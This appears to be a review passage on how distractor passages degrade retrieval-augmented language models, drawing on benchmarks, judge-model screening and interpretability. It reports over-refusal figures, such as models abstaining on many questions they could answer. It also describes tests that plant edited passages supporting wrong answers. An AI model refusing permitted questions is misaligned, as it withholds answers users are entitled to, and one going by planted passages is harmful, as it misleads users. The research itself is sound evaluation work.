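Results from newer experiments vary widely. A leading 2025 model lost more than half its score on two benchmarks in one experiment, while a 2026 model lost only a point or two in another. Differences in test setup explain much of this gap.

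### What NoisyBench measured

The largest reported losses come from NoisyBench, introduced in *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026). It consists of 2,766 questions from eleven existing benchmarks, with noise added. Three of the benchmarks (SealQA, MultihopRAG and MuSiQue) ask questions about documents. The other eight cover mathematics, science, logic, social bias, models' attitudes to themselves and their survival, and customer-service tasks that require tools.

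Each question appeared in four conditions: no distractor, random documents, random chat histories, and a hard distractor. Most of the added texts had over 12,000 tokens, far more than a typical set of retrieved passages.

The hard distractors for the three document benchmarks came from the original datasets, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote those for the other eight. It was instructed to produce a long document that resembled the question and made it harder without changing the correct answer. In one example, a customer wants a cheap flight from New York to Seattle, and the added text discusses frequent-flyer status and a half-remembered offer of a free checked bag. A model then checked that each distractor left the question intact and did not give away the answer. This check removed 2.7% of the samples.

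Lee and colleagues mostly scored models by whether any of several attempts succeeded. If a model answers a question *n* times and *c* of its answers are correct, its score is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. This is the chance that a random set of *k* answers includes at least one correct one. They used a *k* of 8 unless the original benchmark specified another value, so a model could fail several times and still get full credit.

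The table shows the scores on the three document benchmarks, first without a distractor and then with a hard one.

| Model | SealQA | MultihopRAG | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.6 → 64.0 | 84.0 → 33.0 | 87.3 → 37.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.4 → 59.2 | 77.0 → 31.0 | 82.0 → 45.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60.4 → 41.4 | 70.0 → 63.3 | 80.0 → 67.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60.4 → 37.6 | 77.0 → 72.4 | 85.0 → 64.3 |
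| Qwen3 30B | 54.4 → 41.5 | 65.0 → 28.0 | 75.0 → 22.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 52.8 → 31.7 | 75.8 → 29.0 | 70.0 → 16.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 8B | 36.0 → 21.1 | 73.0 → 26.0 | 60.0 → 8.1 |

Random documents did Gemini 2.5 Pro much less harm. Its scores with them were 65.1, 81.0 and 85.0.

How much a model loses to noisy context depends on the benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 51 points on MultihopRAG and almost nothing on SealQA, while gpt-oss-120b lost under 5 points on MultihopRAG and 23 on SealQA. This suggests that general distractibility doesn't fully explain the losses, since the same models should then do badly on all three benchmarks.

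The MultihopRAG figures also call for caution because Lee and colleagues don't specify whether the evidence passages stayed in the prompt when they added the hard distractors. If some of the evidence was missing, its absence accounts for part of the drop. Their examples suggest that at least some prompts contained it. For a question about who has won the Grammy for Album of the Year most often, the text presented as a hard distractor contains fan comments about Taylor Swift's four wins, but also a passage crediting the sound engineer Serban Ghenea with five.

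The scores also changed between experiments. Qwen3 30B scored 28.0 on MultihopRAG with hard distractors in the main results, but what appears to be the same model scored 61.0 under the same condition as the untrained baseline in a later experiment. This 33-point difference is larger than most of the effects in the study.

### Why the headline averages look so bad

The paper's abstract reports a drop of "up to 80%". This figure is for the distilled 8-billion-parameter model, whose average over the eleven benchmarks fell from 32.4 to 6.3 with hard distractors. The average is a harmonic mean:

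H = n / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/xₙ)

A very low score has a large reciprocal, so it can make up most of the sum of reciprocals. On the retail customer-service benchmark, this model's score fell from 10.2 to 0.8. The reciprocal of 0.8 is 1.25, while the reciprocals of the other ten scores add up to about 0.49. The ordinary average of the same eleven scores falls from 48.5 to 26.8, a drop of 45%.

The choice of average matters less for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its harmonic mean fell by 38% and its ordinary average by 29%, from 80.2 to 57.0. That is still a large loss, though most of the eleven benchmarks don't test answering from retrieved documents.

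Some of the generated distractors may also have changed the correct answer, despite the filter. The benchmark on social bias often describes two people and asks a question that the description can't settle, so the correct reply is that there isn't enough information. One question names two parents, Noor and Miguel, and asks who strictly obeys their husband. The added document told stories about both, and according to the model's reasoning, Noor accepted her husband's view in one of them. The model chose Noor, which counted as an error, but a person who took the document to be about the same Noor might have chosen her too. DeepSeek-R1's score on this benchmark fell from 93.0 to 33.7 with hard distractors, and it is unclear how much of the drop is due to bias or confusion and how much to reasonable use of the text.

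### Longer reasoning and tools

When the context contained hard distractors, longer reasoning went with lower accuracy on every benchmark that Lee and colleagues tested. They studied reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. They had the models answer each question five times, sorted the five answers by length and compared their accuracy. Without distractors, longer reasoning went with higher accuracy on MuSiQue and the retail benchmark and with lower accuracy on two others.

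Because each comparison was between answers to the same question, differences in difficulty can't explain the result. But the result doesn't show that thinking longer causes mistakes, since a model may write more because it is already confused. Asked for the highest city in the state where Dell ranks sixth by revenue, one model quickly found the passage that identified Texas. It then worked through passages about Tennessee, Oklahoma, Nevada and Lake Superior, and found an elevation for Fort Davis, the correct answer, but answered Austin.

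Distractors more similar to the question also led to longer reasoning and lower accuracy. Longer distractors did not lead to longer reasoning, so the extra reasoning was probably about text that looked useful.

Lee and colleagues also gave the reasoning models tools, including a retriever and a calculator, and let them work in several steps as agents. The agents did better than the bare models without noise but worse than them in all three noisy conditions. Lee and colleagues suggest that agents rely on what their tools return, that an early mistake carries over into later steps, and that noise leads to poor searches that bring in more noise. They did not test these explanations separately.

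*TRIO* (2026) provides similar evidence from Search-R1, a system trained to search as it reasons. The study replaced some of the top five retrieved passages with ones ranked around 1,000th. Search-R1 exactly matched the reference answer on 15.3% of MuSiQue questions with one passage replaced, but on only 1.4% with three replaced. Replacing passages can remove evidence as well as add noise, but most of the other systems lost far less accuracy from the same replacements. On a second benchmark, Search-R1 fell only from 19.2% to 16.0%, so the large drop may be specific to MuSiQue.

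### Training models to find the useful text

NoisyBench also compared ways to make a model more robust. The simplest was a prompt that guides the model through finding and using the relevant documents. The others trained the model on a separate set of questions, some with distractors, some with helpful background text that did not contain the answer, and some with both.

One training method was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. Another was reinforcement learning, in which the model tries different answers and is rewarded for correct ones. Lee and colleagues then added a second reward. The model had to use a marked part of its response to copy or paraphrase the helpful information, and a judge model gave the reward if this part matched the reference text.

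The table gives each model's harmonic mean over the eleven benchmarks with hard distractors.

| Method | Qwen3 4B | DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 8B | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 6.3 | 41.6 |
| Prompting | 25.0 | 14.4 | 42.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 16.7 | 14.7 | 27.5 |
| Reward for a correct answer | 31.5 | 23.4 | 42.3 |
| Reward for a correct answer and for finding the helpful information | 33.4 | 25.6 | 44.4 |

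Prompting barely helped the two Qwen models. It seems to have more than doubled the 8B model's average, but this is mostly because the harmonic mean is sensitive to low scores, and the retail score rose from 0.8 to 3.5. On SealQA, the same prompt lowered that model's score from 21.1 to 13.2.

Supervised fine-tuning made both Qwen models much worse. Lee and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites existing abilities. By contrast, Yoran and colleagues had success with fine-tuning Llama 2, but that model had no learned reasoning habits to lose, and they trained it on much the same kind of question as they tested.

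The second reward raised the average for all three models by about 2 points over the reward for correct answers alone. On the three document benchmarks, Qwen3 30B improved by about 2 points each, but the 8B model did worse on all three than with the simple reward, falling from 34.3 to 30.3 on MuSiQue. So most of the 8B model's gain in robustness when answering from documents came from ordinary reinforcement learning.

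Lee and colleagues also tried three methods that use a language model to refine the prompt or build up notes for later questions. These brought little improvement. They removed only part of the noise and sometimes discarded information the model needed. Discarding needed information is also the main risk with a screening judge.

### Adding distractors while keeping the evidence

The cleanest way to measure the harm from distractors is to keep all the evidence in the prompt and add distractors. *UTILMEM* (Qing, Shi and Vosoughi, 2026) did this with a chatbot's records of past conversations. The user asked for something like a plan or a summary that drew on several earlier sessions, for example about fitness or personal finance. Some of the added sessions shared keywords with the evidence but had a different purpose, and others were about unrelated subjects. The researchers shuffled all the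 sessions so that position would not favour the evidence.

They first had the generator write a reference answer from the evidence alone, and gave this answer a score of 10. Two judges, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, then graded each new answer against it from 1 to 10. The average grade *s* becomes a percentage:

quality retained = 100 × (s − 1) / 9

| Generator | 10 unrelated sessions | 10 similar sessions | 40 similar sessions |
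|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 66.8 | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.6 | 59.2 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | 71.3 | 63.1 | 57.2 |

Similar sessions did more harm than unrelated ones, though the gap was smaller for larger models. All three generators lost a quarter of the reference quality with an average of 1.5 to 2.2 similar sessions, and quality declined little further after about ten sessions.

If this holds for retrieved passages, a judge that removes half of the distractors may help very little, and it would need to remove nearly all of them to help much. Cutting 40 similar sessions to ten would have raised Qwen3-30B's score by less than one point.

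However, the steep early drop may be partly an artefact. For the score with no distractors, Qing and colleagues had the judge lightly paraphrase the reference answer instead of having the generator write a new one, so the score was near the maximum. A long plan can be good in many ways, so even a good new one will differ from the reference. Some of the loss after the first distractor may come from that difference rather than from the distractor. The comparison between similar and unrelated sessions doesn't have this problem, since both involve new answers.

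*MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on real documents and found much smaller losses. It used 270 questions that people had written about 85 long documents, such as research papers and financial reports. The model always received the document with the answer, either alone or with two or four others of 10 to 40 pages each. To choose these other documents, the researchers searched for ones on the same topic and discarded any whose title and abstract let Claude Haiku 4.5 answer the question. A person then checked the rest.

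For a comparison at similar length, they added documents that had served as topical distractors for other questions. A language model graded the answers.

| What the model received | gpt-5-mini | gemini-3.5-flash | grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source document alone | 76.3% | 73.3% | 74.4% |
| With 2 random documents | 76.7% | 72.2% | 72.6% |
| With 2 topical documents | 73.7% | 71.1% | 73.3% |
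| With 4 random documents | 74.8% | 71.1% | 70.7% |
| With 4 topical documents | 70.7% | 72.6% | 68.2% |

Four topical documents lowered the accuracy of gpt-5-mini and grok-4.3 by about 6 points each, and both drops are statistically significant. Gemini's accuracy hardly changed. The difference between topical and random documents is clear only for gpt-5-mini (3 to 4 points), and each figure comes from a single run. Even so, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that distractors routinely halve a model's accuracy.

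One likely reason for the small losses is that a document on the same topic isn't necessarily a hard distractor. Luo and colleagues chose documents for their similarity to the source and did not measure how often those documents led models to answer incorrectly. Many of the questions also concern details of one report, and another company's report may not contain a plausible wrong answer. By contrast, a passage about the horse of Napoleon's first wife contains a plausible wrong answer to a question about the colour of Napoleon's horse.

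The type of noise also mattered more than its length in NoisyBench. When Lee and colleagues mixed different kinds of distractors at a constant total length, the mixtures that included hard distractors hurt performance the most.

Larger models are generally more robust to noise, but the benefit levels off. Lee and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and found the clearest improvement between 4 and 8 billion, and almost no difference between 14 and 32 billion. Training may matter more than size once the benefit levels off, which would help explain why gemini-3.5-flash did so well.

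None of these experiments used the strongest models of late 2026, and gpt-5-mini and gemini-3.5-flash are the cheaper versions in their families. *RAGStress* (2026) includes a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, but mostly tests retrieved passages that someone has corrupted, for example by changing facts or numbers. It is therefore uncertain how much ordinary distractors harm the best current models. The results for gemini-3.5-flash suggest that the harm could be small when the evidence is present and the distractors only share its topic.

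### Whether the order of passages matters

If a model attends most to the beginning and end of its prompt, a developer might reduce the harm from noise by putting the best passages there. Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) tested this idea with open models of 3 to 70 billion parameters.

The first experiment placed one answer passage at different positions among weak distractors, which seldom lead a model to give an answer. With five passages, Qwen 2.5 7B answered 79.0% of the questions correctly when the answer passage came second and 82.7% when it came last, right before the question. Replacing one weak distractor with a hard one lowered accuracy by about 6 points on average. The drop was larger when the hard distractor was at the end of the list than when it was in the middle.

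One question was when the United States last hosted the Olympics. The passage with the answer came second and mentioned the 2002 Winter Games in Salt Lake City. A hard distractor listed only the Summer Games. The model answered 1996 when this distractor came last and 2002 when it came third.

Position mattered much less with real search results. The researchers tried several orders for the top five passages, including one that put the highest-ranked passages in the model's favoured positions. For Llama 3.3 70B, accuracy ranged from 74.3% to 75.5%. Across the models and retrievers tested, no order did significantly better than a random shuffle.

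Good retrievers rank hard distractors near the top along with answer passages, so moving the top results to the best positions gives both more influence on the model's answer. Order can still change the answer to a particular question, as in the Olympics example, but a developer can't use this without knowing which passages are distractors.

Lee and colleagues found that chat history did the most harm when it came after the question, because models tended to respond to the last message instead of the question. They recommend putting the question at the end.

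### When the model already knows the answer

*URAG* (Nguyen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model that knows a fact ignores passages that don't mention it, by adding ten random documents to the ten that a retriever had found. The generator, Llama 3.1 8B, answered multiple-choice questions.

The extra documents had no effect on ODEX, a programming benchmark where closed-book accuracy was 88%. On two other benchmarks, accuracy fell sharply for most of the RAG methods tested. One consists of questions about a large code repository (21% closed-book accuracy), and the other consists of claims made in conversation that the model must check (47%).

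Nguyen and colleagues conclude that strong prior knowledge makes a model less sensitive to noise. A simpler possibility is that noise mainly reduced the benefit of retrieval, whatever the model knew. On ODEX, ordinary retrieval gave 86%, slightly below the closed-book score, so there was no benefit for noise to reduce. On the other two benchmarks, retrieval had raised accuracy to 76% and 72%.

Irrelevant passages can also push a model's accuracy below its closed-book level. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a new base model (one without the later training that turns a model into an assistant), describes a test of this. The prompt contained four example questions with answers, followed by a new question. One version had no documents. In the other, each example came with documents that supported its answer, but the new question came with documents that lacked the answer.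 Scores were 30% to 40% lower in the second version. Training on questions with irrelevant documents reduced this drop to 10%.

The four examples in the prompt may have contributed to this result. The answer was in the documents each time, which may have led the model to look there for the fifth answer too. The prompt can therefore affect whether a model uses what it learned in training.

### How instructions turn noise into refusals

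Many RAG prompts forbid the model to use its own knowledge. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) measured the effect of this instruction when retrieval fails completely. The test consisted of 147 runs of a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B on 37 questions about well-known facts.

When the model received no passages and was told to answer from its own knowledge, it was correct 83.7% of the time. In another condition, it received three true but irrelevant passages. The prompt told it to answer "based ONLY on the provided context" and to reply "Not enough information" if the context was insufficient. It abstained in all 147 runs.

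The model was following its instructions when it refused to answer. They told it not to use anything it had learned in training and to refuse if the passages didn't contain the answer, which was the case here. If the passages had misled the model, it would have given wrong answers, but it gave none.

These refusals are correct for a company that wants every answer to come from its own documents, but a plain accuracy score counts them as errors. MUDDLE's prompt also restricted the model to the documents, and the study counted refusals as errors, so some of the losses it reports may be refusals.

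This was a small test of one small model, and not every model follows such instructions so strictly. In Zhou and colleagues' study, ten irrelevant passages led Qwen-2.5-7B to decline about a third of the questions it could otherwise answer. *LIT-RAGBench* (Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 models that were told to answer from the given documents and to admit when they lacked evidence. The questions were about invented companies, products and people, so the models couldn't have learned the answers in training.

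For 60 of the 114 questions, the evidence was missing, incomplete or contradictory, so the model should have abstained. For the other 54, some documents contained an answer and other related documents did not. The table shows how often some of the models abstained correctly, and how often they abstained even though the documents contained an answer.

| Model | Correct abstention, Japanese | Correct abstention, English | Needless abstention, Japanese | Needless abstention, English |
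|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.0% | 96.7% | 14.8% | 37.0% |
| GPT-5 | 90.0% | 93.3% | 3.7% | 9.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% | 88.3% | 0.0% | 9.3% |
| o3 | 81.7% | 83.3% | 1.9% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0% | 83.3% | 20.4% | 22.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4 was the best at abstaining when it should, but in English it also refused 20 of the 54 questions it could have answered. GPT-5 was nearly as good at abstaining and refused only 5 of those 54. Llama 3.1 8B did poorly both at abstaining when it should and at answering when it could, so a model that refuses more often isn't always more careful.

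If distractors make the evidence harder to find, removing them could reduce needless refusals. But if the retriever found no passage containing the answer, a model given the same instruction would have to refuse even if every distractor were removed.

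## Whether models recognise the passages that mislead them

To screen its retrieved passages, a generator must identify the ones that would mislead it. But the passages most likely to mislead it are those it mistakes for evidence, and it will also approve these when it acts as the judge. Using another model as the judge helps only if different passages mislead that model.

### Measuring how distracting a passage is

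*The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025) introduces the score of the same name that Cuconasu and colleagues later used to identify hard distractors. The score is the probability that a model answers a question instead of outputting "NO-RESPONSE" when it gets one passage that lacks the answer. The prompt forbids the model to use its own knowledge.

The software reads the probability of the first token of "NO-RESPONSE" without the model having to write anything, so the score takes about as much computation as a yes-or-no relevance judgement. To make sure the passages lacked the answer, the researchers discarded any that contained the text of the reference answer or from which a separate model could infer it.

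With this prompt, the model is in effect judging whether the passage holds the answer. It never does, so the correct response is always to abstain. A distracting effect of 0.9 therefore means the model has a 90% chance of treating a useless passage as if it held the answer. Hard distractors are defined as passages that score above 0.8, so this model, with this prompt, has more than an 80% chance of failing to screen out each one.

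A different prompt might work better, and a high score sometimes has a cause other than the passage. Falcon 3 3B had very high scores for most passages because it often ignored the instruction to abstain. A model may also know the answer and give it despite the instruction. Amiraz and colleagues argue that this would raise the scores of all passages for a question about equally, so the scores can still be used to compare them. But their argument doesn't justify the fixed cut-off of 0.8, since raising every score could push more passages above it.

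Most scores were near 0 or 1, with 72% of Llama 3.1 8B's and about 90% of the Qwen models' below 0.2 or above 0.8. The models were therefore usually confident about passages that misled them. Yu and colleagues similarly found that small judges overrated passages with high confidence.

A passage that contains the answer should also make the model likely to answer. In *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs*, Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) use the same probability to score both kinds of passage, counting it as positive if the passage contains the answer and negative if it doesn't. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet check each passage for the answer, and they gave it the reference answer to do so. A judge in a working RAG system has no reference answer, so it can't use this method to tell a very useful passage from a very misleading one.

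### What hard distractors do to the answer

Amiraz and colleagues then tested whether the score predicts harm when the evidence is present. They gave models the annotated answer passage from Natural Questions, either alone or with one distractor, and averaged the two-passage results over both orders. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly with the answer passage alone, and how many percentage points it lost with a distractor added.

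| Model | Answer passage alone | Loss with a weak distractor | Loss with a hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.6 | 3.2 | 11.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.6 | 0.5 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.1 | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| Falcon 3 3B | 78.5 | 4.4 | 11.4 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 84.1 | 2.6 | 10.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 80.9 | 5.4 | 11.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 82.4 | 2.0 | 8.7 |

One hard distractor lowered each model's score by between 6 and 11.5 points. The largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, lost the least, falling from 81.1% to 75.2%. Llama 3.1 8B, which has about a ninth as many parameters, lost only slightly more, falling from 80.6% to 73.9%. These losses are far smaller than the worst that Lee and colleagues reported for NoisyBench, but a single short passage caused them.

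Adding more hard distractors may not do much more harm. When Trappolini and colleagues put four distractors beside one answer passage, accuracy was 5 to 9 points lower with hard distractors than with weak ones. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, scored 90.3% with weak distractors and 83.5% with hard ones. In the study that used a single distractor, the gap was 5 to 8 points. The comparison is rough because the two studies scored answers differently, but it fits the finding by Qing and colleagues that the first few distractors do most of the damage.

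The type of passage also matters. Besides retrieving distractors, Amiraz and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write four kinds:

- passages on a related topic
- passages about a hypothetical or past situation in which the answer would be different
- passages that give a wrong answer and deny it
- passages that give a wrong answer as a conjecture

The conjectures were the most distracting of the four types on average, and the related-topic passages were the least. This suggests that models are fairly good at rejecting text that is only related to the subject, but worse at rejecting text that contains a plausible answer. Retrieved passages were more distracting than most of the artificial ones, so the problem isn't limited to artificial text.

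### Why reranking can leave worse distractors

Among retrieved passages without the answer, the higher-ranked ones were more distracting. Adding a reranker further raised the average distracting effect of those in the top five for every model tested. The reranker scores passages higher when they appear to answer the question, so a passage without the answer ranks high only if it is fairly convincing.

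A judge would select for hard distractors in the same way. Suppose a search returns 12 weak distractors and 3 hard ones, and a judge removes 90% of the weak ones but only 30% of the hard ones. On average, 1.2 weak and 2.1 hard distractors survive, so the share of hard ones rises from 20% to 64% even though their number falls. A judge that only deletes passages can't add hard distractors, but a reranker that fills a fixed number of places can replace weak distractors with hard ones.

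*When Does Selection Replace Extraction?* (2026) found a related effect in a test of memory for AI agents. The test included 209 questions about things the stored conversations never mentioned, so the model should have abstained. With three passages chosen by similarity, it abstained 63.6% of the time. This fell to 54.1% when Jev, the decision model that Fernandes and Pereira tested as a judge, reranked the passages, and to 48.8% when a language model did. With 20 passages the order was reversed, and the model abstained 47.8% of the time with similarity search, 49.3% with Jev and 53.1% with the language model. On a second benchmark, however, Jev did worse than similarity search even with 20 passages. The effect is probably real but depends on how many passages the generator receives.

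### Whether a second model would notice

Amiraz and colleagues found that the distracting-effect scores of all seven models put passages in much the same order, as measured by Spearman correlation, which compares rankings and ignores the size of the scores. They conclude that distracting effect depends mostly on the passage and not much on the model. This makes it less likely that one model could screen out the passages that mislead another.

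Their individual examples are more varied. The table gives the distracting effect of four passages, each for a different question.

| Model | "One Piece" | "On the Road Again" | First airbag | "Roses are red" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Falcon 3 3B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
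| Falcon 3 7B | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.00 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The second question was which film has the song "On the Road Again". The answer is *Honeysuckle Rose*. Claude wrote the distractor, which states that many people believe the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*, "though it's not actually correct", so rejecting it takes only careful reading. Llama 3.3 70B almost always rejected it, while the three smallest models almost always accepted it. Falcon 3 3B even answered *Smokey and the Bandit II* when the prompt also contained the passage with the right answer. Using a 70-billion-parameter model to judge the passages would very likely have prevented that mistake.

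In the "One Piece" example, the question was when the animated series first aired on Cartoon Network, and the answer is April 2005. The distractor is a real passage about a later dubbed version that reached the channel in September 2007. Nothing in it indicates that an earlier version existed, so a person who read only this passage might well accept it too. A larger model can reject it only if it has already learned the date or can compare the passage with another one. A listwise judge has an advantage because its input may also include the passage with the earlier date.

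The strong correlation is compatible with the "On the Road Again" example because larger models can give lower distraction scores overall and still give the same passages the highest scores. With a fixed cut-off, a larger judge would then remove many distractors that mislead a small generator, but the passages it missed would tend to be the ones that mislead every model. A particular passage can also mislead a larger model more than a smaller one. "Roses are red" misled Llama 3.1 8B but hardly affected the 3-billion-parameter version.

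Using a large judge for a small generator reverses a common design, in which a small model screens passages for a large one. It is also unclear why the larger model shouldn't write the answer itself. Reading passages one at a time and replying with one word takes less compute than writing long answers, but the saving may be small when the answers are short and factual.

If the generator is already among the strongest models, any model used as a judge will be weaker or about as strong. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied how often judges make the same errors when choosing the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time on one benchmark. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.20 among five small open models. Frontier models from different companies shared about as many errors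 as those from the same company.

Here is what such a correlation would mean for screening. If generator and judge each have error rate *e*, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, then

p(judge wrong | generator wrong) = e + ρ(1 − e)

If a judge and a generator each have an error rate of 8% and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, the judge would be wrong in about 60% of the cases that the generator gets wrong, compared with 8% if their errors were independent. The errors of a frontier judge and a small open model had a correlation of only 0.07. At their average error rates of 11% and 34%, the judge would be wrong in about 14% of the cases that the small model got wrong.

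These errors are about pairs of responses, so the figures for passages could be quite different. Some of the shared errors may also be mistakes in the benchmark's labels, which would make several good judges appear wrong on the same items. The correlation barely changed when Hossain and colleagues adjusted for each item's difficulty, as measured by the small models, but this doesn't rule out bad labels.

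*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

Adding weaker judges doesn't necessarily improve the verdict, even though it brings in more independent opinions. When Hossain and colleagues combined six frontier models with five small ones, the majority was right 91.5% of the time. The three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reached 93.3% on their own.

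### Missing answers and wrong answers

Small models can be good at noticing that an answer is missing, but a misleading passage can still lead them to answer wrongly. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) gave three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters five highly ranked passages that lacked the answer, and told them to abstain if the context was insufficient. They answered at most 3% of the questions. Setiawan then replaced one of the five with a passage that had contained the answer but was edited to support a wrong one. In a passage about a song's singer, for example, "Tami Lynn" became "Anne Archer". The models now answered 41.6% of the questions. Of those answers, 63% matched the planted answer and only 3% were correct. Asking the models to reason first changed little.

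The 3% figure is hard to reconcile with the high scores in *The Distracting Effect*, since both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B. Setiawan required the models to enter "answer" or "abstain" in a separate field, which may have improved their decisions about when to answer. His retrieved passages may also have contained fewer plausible wrong answers. Neither study tests these explanations, but the difference in results suggests that a distracting effect may not be a fixed limit on what a model can recognise.

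Better reading can't catch the edited passages, because nothing in the prompt contradicts them, so the model needs outside information. Setiawan had the model abstain whenever its answer conflicted with a confident closed-book answer. This cut the answers to misleading questions to 13.3% but also discarded many correct answers, as expected, since retrieval is most useful when the model's own knowledge is wrong. A less strict check, in which a second model looked for contradictions between the passages and the closed-book answer, kept more correct answers but failed when the generator's memory contained the same error as the passage.

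Larger models have had trouble with flawed passages too. In *RefusalBench* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 had the best refusal accuracy on questions based on Natural Questions, at 73.0%, but scored 36.1% on a set with several documents per question. GPT-4o failed to refuse in only 4.3% of the cases where it should have, but it also refused over 60% of the questions it could have answered. Newer models may well do better.

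In *Sieve and Sage*, Won, An and Lee (2026) use a small trained classifier, rather than the generator, to spot misleading passages. The classifier reads the question and all the passages together, and if it detects conflicting or altered evidence, the system abstains. Otherwise, Llama 3 8B either answers or abstains for lack of evidence. They trained the classifier on one kind of altered document, in which a wrong name or other wrong answer had been swapped in, but their tests also included denials and text shifted to another subject. They report large gains over models that had to do everything in one step.

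The system rejects the whole set of passages, including the one with the right answer, and the scoring counts this as correct. Rejecting the whole set makes sense in medicine, where a wrong answer can be dangerous, but it doesn't show that the classifier could pick out the bad passage. The altered documents were also artificial, so a classifier trained on them may have partly learned to detect signs of how they were made.

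### Training a model on what distracts it

Amiraz and colleagues also used their scores to train generators. They built three training sets from 800 Natural Questions questions, each paired with five passages. Two sets used the top search results, one with reranking and one without. The third used the most distracting passages they could find or have written for the purpose, and included a passage containing the answer in half of the examples. The table shows how Llama 3.1 8B did on other questions from the same dataset.

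| Training passages | Accuracy without an answer passage | Accuracy with an answer passage | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 12.8 | 56.7 | 40.3 |
| Top results | 21.0 | 62.4 | 46.9 |
| Top results, reranked | 19.9 | 63.2 | 47.0 |
| Hard distractors | 32.0 | 59.8 | 49.4 |

Training on hard distractors helped most when no passage in the prompt contained the answer. In that case, it raised accuracy by 19 points, compared with 8 or less for training on ordinary passages. When the answer was present, training on hard distractors raised accuracy by 3 points and ordinary training raised it by about 6.

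The overall lead of the model trained on the third set, which contains hard passages, depends on the test questions. On the part of the test set with the same kind of hard passages, it scored 47.6%, against 39.1% for either alternative. On the part with ordinary top results, it scored 51.8%, below the 54.9% of the model trained on such results. The ordinary training data would therefore have been the better choice for a pipeline that uses ordinary top results.

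It is also unclear whether the model learned to recognise bad passages or just to rely less on all passages. When no passage contained the answer, the model could only answer correctly from memory, and training rewarded it for doing so. Relying less on all passages would explain why it improved less when a passage did contain the answer. Because the prompt always asked for an answer, the results don't show whether the model became better at abstaining.

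### Choosing the right source and still answering wrongly

An experiment with images casts doubt on the assumption so far that a model which recognises a distractor is safe from it. In *Back to the Question*, Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026) asked questions about one image and added up to five irrelevant images. With five, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL, a 7-billion-parameter model, fell by an average of 13.1 points across five benchmarks.

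The model picked the right image more than 81% of the time on every benchmark, and over 99% of the time on two of them. But naming the right image in the prompt recovered only 2.3 points of accuracy, while removing the other images after a correct choice restored accuracy fully.

Length explains only part of the loss. When Huynh and colleagues replaced the irrelevant images with black ones of the same size, the average loss across three models fell from 13.3 points to 3.2. But Du and colleagues found that length alone caused large losses with text, though at 30,000 tokens. If the image result carries over to passages, it is a good argument for screening, because deleting a passage can help even when the generator can already identify it as irrelevant.

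### How unrelated text weakens the right answer

Kukreja and colleagues looked inside text models for the cause of such losses. In their example about the capital of Germany, the sentence "Computers are useful" lowers the model's support for "Berlin", even though the sentence contains no other answer.

A language model keeps a vector for every token in the prompt and updates these vectors over a few dozen layers. Each layer has two kinds of component. An attention head moves information between positions. It adds up what it reads at earlier positions *p*, using the attention weights *aₚ* (which sum to 1), and adds the result to the vector at the current position:

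head output = Σ aₚ vₚ

Here *vₚ* is the information the head takes from position *p*. The other component, an MLP, works on one position at a time and adds information associated with the token there. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A token with logit *z* gets a probability proportional to e^z.

Kukreja and colleagues traced the effect of the unrelated sentence, which they call the intrusion pathway, through these components:

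1. The MLPs add facts associated with Germany to the vector for "Germany". They do this about as strongly with the unrelated sentence as without it, so the model has not lost the knowledge. They also add associations to "Computers".
2. Some attention heads copy words from earlier in the prompt to the final position, whether or not the words are relevant. "Computers" can therefore reach the position where the model computes its answer.
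3. Other heads seek out the answer. When the added text states it, they give it 19% to 27% of their attention. They give unrelated text only about 1%, so this part of the model does tell the two apart.
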